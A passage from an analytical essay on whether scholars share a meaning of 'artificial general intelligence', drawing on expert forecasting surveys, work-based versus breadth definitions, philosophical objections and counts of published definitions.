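Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI have mostly avoided the term AGI in their main question, asking instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define by work. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 170 people answered. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040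 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. Only 29 of them came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, and AGI researchers had the highest response rate.

A much larger survey used a stricter wording. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues, and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025). They defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

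Another group of respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", which the survey defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same. The question about tasks had 1,714 respondents, and the one about occupations had 774.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance in 5 years, 50 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 60. The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The headline dates, often called medians, are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent. The team had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

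| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates record what AI researchers thought in 2023, almost three years before GPT-6 Astra, and are weak evidence of when anything will happen. No direct successor had appeared by early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. The closest to a successor is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which published its first results in November 2025. Its median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century", but that is a forecast about society and can't be used to update a date for HLMI.

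### Why the answers were 69 years apart

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they could presumably do every job, because jobs consist of tasks. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only slightly later if combining tasks into a job is difficult. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, asks whether respondents really expect such machines to exist for several generations before anyone makes full use of them.

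It is possible that no respondent held that view. The team gave different versions of its questions to different random groups, so people did not have to reconcile a date for tasks with a date for occupations. It is unclear why similar groups of researchers gave such different answers to the two wordings.

The order of the questions may explain much of the difference between the answers about occupations and those about tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace judges until 2150 can't consistently say that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. The people asked about tasks didn't answer these questions first, and many may have pictured typical tasks instead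 of the hardest ones.

The question about tasks also included the assumption that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, while the question about occupations did not. Respondents may have given later dates for occupations to allow for wars and disasters, but this effect would have to be very large to account for the full 69-year difference.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This explanation doesn't fit very well with the jobs that respondents thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, much of which is physical, came third with 56.

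The preprint also raises the possibility that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace workers. This is plausible, because the RAND review makes the same mistake even though its reviewers had months to check the wording. It says that the estimate for full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to disregard adoption.

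Forecasts varied widely with the question format, even when the definition was identical. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. The 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Because the format alone doubled the forecast, it would be wrong to attribute the whole 69 years to the difference in meaning between "tasks" and "occupations".

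Still, between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. Researchers seem to think about different things when they read the two phrases, even though one nearly implies the other. An author who writes "AGI" without defining it risks similar confusion, since some readers will imagine a machine that can do any task and others an economy without jobs.

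### How work definitions differ from breadth definitions

| Source | What the machine must do | Share required | Does cost matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Tasks that people do for pay | Most | No |
| Müller and Bostrom | Human professions | Most | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Yes, to decide which work is valuable |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Tasks | All | Yes, the machine must be cheaper |
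| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Occupations | All | Yes, the machine must be cheaper |

None of these wordings excludes physical work. A machine without a body that could do every cognitive task would be AGI according to the reference works. But it could not clean a hotel room, so it would fail both definitions that require everything. Whether it met a definition that requires "most" would depend on how much of the economy is physical work. METR avoids this problem by limiting its definition to non-physical work.

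The difference between "most" and "virtually all" also matters for forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly automate 21.5 percent of these tasks at the time and 60 percent in ten years. The median forecasts were for an even chance of reaching 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. These respondents would have expected AGI in about 2028 if it meant automating most paid tasks, and in about 2068 if it meant automating 99 percent of them.

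If we measure the value of work by wages, whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on prices. Suppose an economy has 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $100,000. A system that can do all of the programming and none of the caring covers 40 percent of the jobs but 69 percent of the wages ($4 million out of $5.8 million), so it does most of the economically valuable work. Now suppose the system is so cheap to run that the price of programming falls by 90 percent. Programming is then worth $400,000 out of $2.2 million, or 18 percent, so the system no longer counts as AGI even though its abilities haven't changed.

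One way to avoid this is to fix the list of jobs and their prices at a chosen date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do something similar when they ask about tasks that people are paid for now. The price condition in HLMI needs a different remedy. A machine that could do everything would not qualify if it cost $1,000 an hour to run, but cheaper electricity could then make it HLMI. Price doesn't matter under breadth definitions, because what someone charges to translate a letter doesn't affect whether they can do it.

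So a machine could satisfy the breadth definition and fail a work definition, or the reverse. The two definitions overlap heavily in practice, since people do most kinds of thinking for pay somewhere. Even unpaid tasks such as comforting a friend have paid counterparts in counselling and care. But a list of jobs, unlike a list of cognitive tasks, gives such tasks a weight that depends on the labour market.

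### Is economic value a measure of intelligence?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that making economic value the main goal of AI research is contentious on both engineering and social grounds. They argue that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated scientific and social questions to economic metrics, and that researchers may then adopt a goal because it pays well rather than because anyone has justified it.

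Another objection is that economic value alone does not exclude unintelligent machines. In 1800 most people in what are now rich countries worked on the land, and machines have since taken over most of the tasks they did. Measured by the jobs and prices of 1800, tractors, threshing machines and power looms do a large part of all economically valuable work, and nobody thinks they are intelligent. OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy rules out a tractor with a driver, and Nilsson's requirement that one system be able to learn many jobs rules out the whole collection, but neither requirement is about economic value.

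Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that they were never trying to measure intelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is no longer whether it can think but whether it can "hold down a job". A government planning for unemployment needs to know this whether or not the machine counts as intelligent. Adams and colleagues made the more modest argument that researchers could agree on a practical goal sooner than on a theory of the mind.

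That is a good reason to study automation, but a weaker reason to call it AGI, since "full automation of labor" is a clearer name. Work is also not always as easy to observe as the defenders suppose. Aguilera Briones finds that a claim of AGI based on test scores remains "indeterminate" under economic definitions without further evidence that machines can substitute for workers. Such evidence may arrive long after the capability. RAND notes in its review that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, though it expects software to spread faster.

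The objections and replies don't settle what scholars mean by AGI, because a definition based on paid work could be contestable and still be the usual one. Economists, similarly, agree on what gross domestic product means but argue about whether it is a good measure of prosperity.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Definitions based on paid work may well be the usual ones in forecasting. To compare forecasts, RAND's review mainly uses AGI to mean systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at least as well as people, in many different domains. The review describes this as similar to OpenAI's wording and related to HLMI. It requires systems only to match humans, while OpenAI's charter requires them to outperform humans. Requiring many domains also adds some of the generality that a purely economic definition lacks.

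The review lists eight definitions in use. The one closest to those in the reference works describes AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters call this "top human-Expert Dominating AI", so in this literature the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks" describes a separately named milestone that is more demanding than AGI as the review defines it.

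The review also reports the HLMI dates as AGI timelines, and at one point attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording about "most human professions" to the 2023 survey, which asked about "every task". The review states that language models drafted most of its text, and they may have introduced the error. Several human reviewers let it pass, which suggests that people who work on forecasts treat these definitions as nearly equivalent.

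That habit is evidence of a loose shared meaning, roughly that AGI can do most or all of what people do for a living, but the evidence comes from a small field. The review says most of the forecasting literature appears on blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in indexed journals, and the surveys that did reach journals asked AI researchers questions that didn't use the word AGI.

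## The case that there is no convention

Many researchers would reject the reference works' claim because they think scholars share no meaning of AGI, but their reasons differ. Some think researchers have not agreed yet but might. Others think agreement is impossible because what people count as intelligence depends on what they value. Still others think general intelligence is not a coherent idea, so there is nothing to agree on. A large survey of usage could show that researchers do agree, but it could not show that the idea is coherent, since people can all use an incoherent phrase in the same way.

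### No agreement yet

In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay in the journal Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) argues that AGI has no established meaning, despite how much companies, governments and newspapers talk about it. She writes that AI researchers hotly debate what the term means and whether it means anything coherent at all. She quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who thinks an AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", alongside OpenAI's definition based on economically valuable work.

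Mitchell's history of the term supports a convention more than her conclusion suggests. Early proponents expected machines to take over all human activities. Researchers then found that it was much easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry, and "the definition of AGI was adjusted accordingly" to cover only cognitive tasks. In her account, Hassabis and OpenAI both made this adjustment, OpenAI by using the word "most", which allows for the physical jobs that robots can't do. She told Scientific American that AGI then came to mean whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. Her history describes one meaning that changed over time, and such a meaning can still be shared if most speakers change it together.

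Goertzel also denies only part of what the reference works report. When he wrote in 2023 that no precise definition was broadly accepted, he added that AGI has "multiple closely related meanings". He lists four:

- having roughly the same sort of general intelligence as humans
- having intelligence that isn't tied to a highly specific set of tasks
- generalizing what one has learned, even to very different contexts
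- taking a broad view and interpreting tasks flexibly in the context of the wider world

Goertzel doesn't think the lack of a crisp definition is necessarily a practical problem. Biologists have no crisp definition of life either, and they still study viruses, which are a borderline case. If the comparison is right, "AGI" is a vague term like "tall", and vague terms can still have a conventional meaning.

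His own choice of words is stronger evidence against the reference works. He uses AGI for something close to the last three meanings and leaves out the comparison with humans. He coins a separate term, "Human-Capable AGI", for a system that can also do everything people do with their intelligence. If AGI already meant the ability to do virtually all human cognitive tasks, adding "Human-Capable" would change almost nothing. Goertzel also mentions that "Human-Level AGI" is a more common term than his own, and its use suggests that other people don't take AGI alone to imply the human level either. However, people sometimes add a redundant word for emphasis, as in "free gift", so the phrase is only modest evidence.

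### The illusion of consensus

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the idea of an illusion of consensus to explain how researchers can discuss AGI despite disagreeing so much about what it means. In this illusion, a shared term gives "a false impression of consensus about goals". Suppose two members of a funding committee both want to support progress toward AGI, but one imagines a machine that learns any new game in a few minutes and the other imagines one that can run an office. They could vote for the same programme and not notice the difference until they have to choose between two projects.

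They believe that the "vast majority" of references to AGI, in research papers as well as news stories and marketing, create this illusion by repeating claims about AGI uncritically, but they don't report a count. They make an exception for Morris and colleagues, who openly examine the disagreements.

Part of their argument is that the word "general" is itself ambiguous. They list eight notions of generality in machine learning:

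- the variety of tasks a system can do
- whether it could be trained for any task or can already do many predefined ones
- whether it works on tasks or data it did not see in training
- the variety of data it can take in or produce
- whether its performance surprises people
- the variety of its goals
- whether it accepts problems stated in a general language
- whether it represents information internally in a general way

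These meanings differ. A program that accepts any problem written in formal logic has a general language, but it may solve hardly any of those problems. Still, an ambiguous word can be part of an unambiguous phrase. People understand what a general practitioner does, even though "general" has many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the last two notions partly to work from 1965, decades before anyone used the term AGI, so the list covers what "general" has meant in AI research as a whole. The second notion is the most relevant because it separates learning definitions from breadth definitions.

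The claim that nobody agrees on a definition can also spread by repetition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author, opens by stating that AGI has no agreed-upon definition, citing Morris and colleagues and Mitchell. But Morris and colleagues' line about 100 experts with 100 definitions was a guess, and Mitchell's essay gives examples rather than a count. These are impressions from people who know the field well, and they are about as reliable as METR's impression that AGI "is commonly defined" by breadth, so neither view can refute the other.

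The number of new definitions doesn't settle whether there is a convention either, because people propose definitions for different reasons. In 2019, metrologists stopped defining the kilogram by a metal cylinder near Paris and began defining it by a physical constant, but this didn't mean that "kilogram" had lacked a settled meaning. Morris and colleagues did something similar with a much vaguer word when they looked for a level that would match many existing definitions. Other authors want to replace the usual meaning or abandon the term. Counting every new definition as a dissent therefore overestimates the disagreement.

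### No agreement possible

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that the proper use of some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, "inevitably involves endless disputes" in which every side can have respectable arguments. He built his theory on the contrast between disputes over whether a picture is painted in oils and disputes over whether it is a work of art. A chemist could settle the first kind, because people usually agree on what "painted in oils" means, but not the second. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to "competence" and "professionalism" in medical education, and explains that disagreement is a defining feature of such concepts, not a defect.

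Gallie illustrates the theory with an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. There are no points and no official judges, and the season never ends. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the true champions and try to win over everyone else. They can't settle the argument by watching more games, because they disagree about what good play is.

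Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie describes: it expresses approval, it is complex, new cases can change it, and rival groups use it while knowing that others disagree. He leaves open whether it meets all seven of Gallie's conditions, especially the one about a shared exemplar. AGI seems to meet some of the conditions much better than others.

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
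|---|---|
| The concept credits a valued achievement | Mostly, although some people who use the term dread AGI |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes, since they can put breadth, learning or paid work first |
| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes, as when researchers dropped physical tasks |
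| Users know that others apply the concept differently, and have some grasp of their criteria | Only some users do |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Unclear |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps people live up to the exemplar | Unclear |

Gallie requires people to know that others dispute their use of a concept, and to defend it against rival uses. If most authors wrongly believe that everyone means the same thing by AGI, they do neither. Critics therefore can't say that the same authors are both contesting the concept in Gallie's sense and under an illusion of consensus. Both could still be true of the field as a whole, if specialists in defining AGI know about the disagreement and most other people don't.

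Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. In his sport, all the teams have adapted their style from the same admired past team, or from a tradition of such teams, which is why they are all playing the same game. Without a common source, the fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers might be playing different games under one name, in which case they could end the argument by using two names.

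The obvious exemplar for AGI is the human mind. Mitchell says that the original goal of AI was general intelligence comparable to ours, and most definitions compare machines with people in some way. If the human mind is the exemplar, researchers who disagree about AGI still agree that it would have the generality of human minds, which is a loose version of the shared meaning found in the reference works. However, Gallie requires every user of the concept to accept the exemplar, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't use a human standard. If there is no shared exemplar, "AGI" may be a single label for several ideas, such as fast learning and the automation of work, and researchers could give each idea its own name. So on Gallie's own theory, either there is a shared core or the disagreement can be resolved, and neither supports the view that agreement is impossible.

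Gallie's theory rules out only a settled meaning, so one use can still be dominant. At any time, one team in his sport has the most supporters, and even its rivals may admit that it is the "effective" champion while denying that it plays best. Similarly, the breadth definition could be the leading or even the majority meaning of AGI while specialists still argue that it is wrong.

Aguilera Briones argues, more cautiously than Gallie's theory might suggest, that evidence about what machines can do won't by itself end the disagreement. This seems right, since a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show whether AGI should mean learning games efficiently. But he allows that a convention might emerge one day, and communities often settle on a meaning without evidence, for example because a standards body chooses one.

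He also scores several families of definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria. He wrote the criteria, chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. More importantly for the question of usage, the scores measure how well a definition could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived. He notes that a definition meant only to give people a shared vocabulary can be much vaguer. A convention needs only a shared vocabulary, so a definition could score badly on his criteria and still be the conventional one.

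### Values and interests

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences in values. "Intelligence", like "health", implies that some abilities are worth having, and people who want different futures will value different abilities. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would therefore require agreeing on political, social and ethical priorities. They don't regard the disagreement as a failure, and they mention work on privacy that welcomes disagreement about what privacy means because it lets the concept adapt to new technology.

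This may overstate how much people must agree on to share a word. A weed is a plant that grows where someone doesn't want it. Gardeners with different values will disagree about whether dandelions are weeds, and they can do so only because they mean the same thing by "weed". AGI is a harder case because people's values affect how they define the term as well as how they apply it. Someone who cares most about jobs may define AGI by jobs, but can still recognize that others usually mean something else.

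People also have interests in how others define AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever controls the definition controls when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations, regulation and research funding. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that developers favour definitions of intelligence that suit their benchmarks or help sell their products, and that various groups attach utopian hopes or dystopian fears to AGI to support their calls for power and resources. People have non-commercial interests too. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was working in AI when the term became popular, told Scientific American that "AGI" worked as "a pejorative", because it implied that researchers with narrower aims weren't doing meaningful work.

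Such interests help explain why people keep proposing definitions, and why definitions deserve extra scrutiny when they come from companies that would profit from meeting them. But they don't show that the term lacks a shared meaning. Food companies have a strong interest in what counts as organic, and shoppers still have a rough idea of what the word means. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the same magazine that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan", but a slogan sells something only if buyers attach a meaning to it. A company that announces AGI under a lenient definition benefits because many listeners will assume a more demanding one. This tactic depends on a rough popular understanding of the term, and it could work even if researchers were divided.

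Interests could even help to create a convention. Aguilera Briones describes most countries as "definition-takers", which regulate and buy AI according to thresholds written by a few laboratories, governments and standards bodies. He sees this as a form of dependence, but it is also one way a few people's definition can become the common one. The laboratories don't currently agree on a definition, so these countries still receive different ones.

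### No coherent concept

The most radical critics object to the idea of general intelligence itself. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote his explanation that the concept needs a frame of reference, a particular domain of thought and action. He concluded that arguments about whether machines might surpass us in general intelligence were "ill-framed and therefore sterile".

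*The Relativity of AGI* gives this view a mathematical form. Since "human-level" does not specify a fixed comparison, the paper defines a system as AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that gives the frequency of each task, a scoring rule, and a budget of time and computing power. One requirement is breadth, meaning the system must pass all but a tolerated share of the tasks drawn from the distribution.

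For example, suppose a system can write any letter but can't plan any journey, and the tolerated failure rate is 5 percent. The system passes if 96 percent of the tasks are letters and 4 percent are journeys, but the same system fails if 90 percent are letters and 10 percent are journeys. The paper concludes that claims of AGI without such details are "not false but undefined".

The paper overstates how fragile the result is. It says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail, but its theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. A system that could do all the original tasks would fail the breadth test only if we replaced more than 5 percent of them with tasks it couldn't do. The letter-writing system would fail after a change of just over one percentage point, but only because it was already close to the limit.

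In ordinary language, people use words like "healthy" without fixing every detail, so the conclusion that such claims are undefined is also too strong. The reference works' definition specifies human cognitive tasks, which is the kind of frame Weizenbaum asked for. It leaves out the other details, but an incomplete definition can still be conventional.

### Whether humans are general

Gopnik's main objection is that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. For instance, the mental flexibility that lets young children learn quickly also makes them poor at long-term planning. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject linear models of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones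 in others.

If they are right, it is a mistake to picture AGI as a point on a scale from insects to geniuses. But the breadth definition doesn't need a scale or a single underlying ability. A machine with 1,000 separate abilities could do virtually all human cognitive tasks, and it could use a flexible program for learning and a more stable one for planning. Even if Gopnik is right that general intelligence doesn't exist, the phrase "general intelligence" can still have a meaning. Physicists can confidently say that perpetual motion machines don't exist because they know what "perpetual motion machine" means.

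Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a more detailed attack in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive our blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since computers easily beat him.

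Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no machine can satisfy a definition of AGI that covers every possible task, and that a definition covering only the tasks humans can do, or only the important ones, isn't really about general intelligence. They support the first claim with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. For example, if a program sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth, any fixed rule for guessing will be right for exactly eight of the 16 possible four-digit sequences. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others. They also test whether each definition is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and every definition they examine fails at least one of these tests.

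Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides could be right about the brain without telling us much about the word. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out the breadth definition, because human tasks are a small and highly patterned part of all possible tasks. The other half of the dilemma is a complaint about the name. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "indivisible", and physicists kept it after they learned to split atoms. AGI could similarly be a poor name for a machine that does what humans do and still be the usual one. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate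 that some readers will call their objection merely semantic, and they answer that a field should name its goal accurately. That is a reason to change how people use the term, and it assumes that they already use it in some recognizable way.

### Which version survives best

Even authors who deny that there is agreement tend to mention one meaning as the familiar one.

| Source | On agreement | On the familiar meaning |
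|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Researchers hotly debate the meaning | The definition narrowed to "cognitive tasks" |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Opinions are "vastly different" | People often use AGI for the goal of human-level intelligence |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | "No consensus" in industry or academia | "One common definition" is AI that can do everything a human can do |
| *The Relativity of AGI* | The term is "conceptually unstable" | "Any intellectual task a human can" is a "widely recurring" formula |

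These remarks carry some weight because writers who argue that a term has no shared meaning have little reason to exaggerate how common one meaning is. But "common" and "widely recurring" suggest at most that one meaning is more common than the others. The familiar meanings in the table also vary in strength, from human-level intelligence to everything a human can do, and none specifies "virtually all".

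The view that researchers have not agreed yet is therefore the strongest, if it is limited to a precise or settled definition. Goertzel's version is the most defensible because he denies that there is an accepted precise definition but accepts that there is a family of related meanings. The view that agreement is impossible needs either a shared exemplar, which would be a kind of agreement, or a better reason why researchers could not adopt separate terms for separate ideas. The arguments that the concept is incoherent are mostly about whether AGI is a clear or useful idea, but people can use a word for the same idea even if that idea is unclear or not useful. If Goertzel is right, an author who writes "AGI" can't count on every specialist to understand it as the ability to do virtually all human cognitive tasks, though that might still be the most common meaning among them.

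## What published collections of definitions show

If scholars usually define AGI by breadth, breadth definitions should turn up often in the tables of definitions that several authors have published. Anyone who counts the entries needs a rule for sorting them, and should fix it before starting, since it is easy to bend a rule toward the answer one expects. Six categories are enough for the published tables:

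- **Breadth:** the system has to match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, or most or all of them, or have general abilities at the human level.
- **Learning:** it has to acquire new skills or cope with unfamiliar situations.
- **Work:** it has to do jobs or economically valuable tasks.
- **Consciousness:** it has to have a mind, real understanding or awareness.
- **Rejection:** the author denies that general intelligence is a usable idea.
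- **Other:** anything else.

The breadth category is deliberately generous, because it accepts "most" and "a wide range" as well as "virtually all".

Many definitions could fit two categories, and imaginary machines help to choose between them. The first machine learns as well as a person but has learned very little so far. If it meets a definition, that definition goes under learning. If it would need more skills first, the definition goes under breadth. The second machine does nearly all paid work but is hopeless at unpaid thinking. A definition that it meets goes under work. If the answer is still unclear, the coder should choose the likelier category and check how much the totals change if the entry moves.

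### Nineteen definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end their 2025 paper with a table of 19 definitions, which they call illustrative. The table covers human-level AI, strong AI and superintelligence as well as AGI, and deliberately includes critics.

Eleven entries are fairly easy to sort. OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's proposal about paid jobs go under work. Chollet's definition and Goertzel's from 2014, which requires good generalization "across various goals and contexts", go under learning. Searle's strong AI really has a mind, and Andrew Smart wrote in 2015 that a strong AI "would have to be conscious". Weizenbaum's entry is a rejection, as is Attard-Frost's, which treats intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance" and appears in the table as a challenge to the usual premises about AGI. The coffee test and a 2012 proposal by Goertzel and others for the architecture of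 a human-like system go under other. The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues go under breadth.

The other eight are harder to classify. In their 2023 book, Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar write that an AI becomes AGI once it surpasses "the smartest humans" at every human cognitive skill. This is close to the reference works' definition and belongs under breadth, but it is a much higher standard than matching "a human" at "virtually all" tasks.

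The words "virtually all" appear only once in the table, in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". His wording closely resembles that of the reference works, but he was describing something far above the human level, so his entry is classified as "other".

Gubrud's definition belongs with those based on work, even though "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations also sounds broad. His test is whether the systems can replace people in those operations.

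The following four views fall under "other." The philosopher David Chalmers requires a system to be at least as intelligent as an average human, but doesn't mention tasks or generality. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors define generality without a human standard, as do Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who want a scorecard covering topics, tasks, languages and other dimensions instead of a yes-or-no answer. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield expects intelligence to take many forms across cultures and species, but he still thinks we should build AI that thinks in ways we can understand, so he doesn't quite reject the goal.

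The definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the hardest to classify. He asks for intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to" a human's. "Flexible" suggests learning, but a machine that had learned very little would hardly be as reliable as a person across many kinds of problem, so he seems slightly more likely to mean breadth.

| Category | Entries | Number |
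|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Marcus; Morris and colleagues; Suleyman and Bhaskar | 3 |
| Learning | Chollet; Goertzel (2014) | 2 |
| Work | Gubrud; Nilsson; OpenAI | 3 |
| Consciousness | Searle; Smart | 2 |
| Rejection | Attard-Frost; Weizenbaum | 2 |
| Other | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig; Bostrom; Chalmers; coffee test; Goertzel and others (2012); Hernández-Orallo and others; Summerfield | 7 |

Only three of the 19 definitions match the breadth definition. A more generous coder could add those of Gubrud, Chalmers and Bostrom, for a total of six. Dropping the comparison with humans would add Goertzel's 2014 definition, Hernández-Orallo's, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, for a total of nine. That is still one short of a majority, and the broader category would have little in common with the reference works' definition.

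On the other hand, most of these entries define something other than AGI. Only seven define AGI by that name: those of Gubrud, Goertzel (2014), OpenAI, Chollet, Marcus, Morris and colleagues, and Suleyman and Bhaskar. Three of the seven define it by breadth, two by learning and two by work. But if we reclassified Marcus's definition under learning, learning would lead, and if we reclassified Gubrud's under breadth, breadth would have a majority of four. We can't conclude much from breadth's lead, because it depends on how we read one sentence by Marcus.

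### Two smaller collections

Morris and colleagues review nine earlier definitions before proposing their own. They report that Legg and Goertzel, who popularized the term among computer scientists, described AGI as a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". Of all the definitions in these collections, this is probably the closest match for the reference works. It doesn't include "most" or "virtually all", but it most naturally means all or nearly all ordinary cognitive tasks. It compares the machine with people in general rather than with the smartest ones. The table of 19 omits this definition.

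Morris and colleagues cite Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field for his part in a breadth definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote the same survey for its sentence about generalization, which counts as learning. Goertzel's own words fit learning better. Suleyman and Bhaskar's book also falls under two categories. Its definition of AGI goes under breadth, but Morris and colleagues take from it the idea of "artificial capable intelligence", which goes under work. Suleyman's proposed test for this is whether an AI given $100,000 can turn it into $1 million within several months. How these tables classify a publication therefore depends partly on which sentence the compiler chose to quote.

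Mixed cases, such as the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition, need a rule. He describes AI that isn't specialized but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". This has the range of a breadth definition, but a machine that could learn those tasks would qualify even if it had learned few of them so far, so the definition goes under learning. Gubrud and OpenAI again go under work, Searle under consciousness and Marcus under breadth. The Turing test and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's proposal go under "other".

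*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), a paper on who is responsible for what AI does, quotes five definitions, none of which uses a human standard. The definition from Goertzel's 2014 survey again goes under "learning". Those from Legg and Hutter and from a 2021 paper by Korteling and others require success in a wide range of environments. They can also go under "learning", although they only imply it. The definitions from Silver and others, about maximizing reward, and from Roli and others, about systems that set their own goals, go under "other".

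| Category | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Calderonio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Work | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Consciousness | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 5 |

Breadth has neither a majority nor a plurality in any of the three collections. Adding the columns would not give a better estimate, because seven of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues review come from works also represented in the table of 19.

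The compilers see more agreement than these numbers suggest. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent AGI" level fits the definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman, so they evidently thought the three were describing machines of roughly the same ability, though the definitions fall under three different categories here (breadth, learning and work). Calderonio writes that there "seems to be an agreement on what an AGI should look like", and identifies its two main features as generality and agency (the ability to act on one's surroundings).

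Calderonio's introduction describes the current idea of AGI as intelligence "benchmarked against human-like cognitive abilities", although none of the five definitions he then quotes contains such a benchmark. He seems to have taken the comparison with humans for granted, as people would if it were a convention. Counting the definitions in his table would not show this.

### Families of definitions

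Two works from 2026 sort definitions into families. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, distinguishes four. Task-breadth definitions require a system to do any intellectual task a human can, about as well as a competent human. Task-transfer definitions require the ability to learn any such task. Capability-ensemble definitions list abilities such as reasoning, memory and planning. Unifying-mechanism definitions are based on a single process, such as a world model, from which those abilities would emerge.

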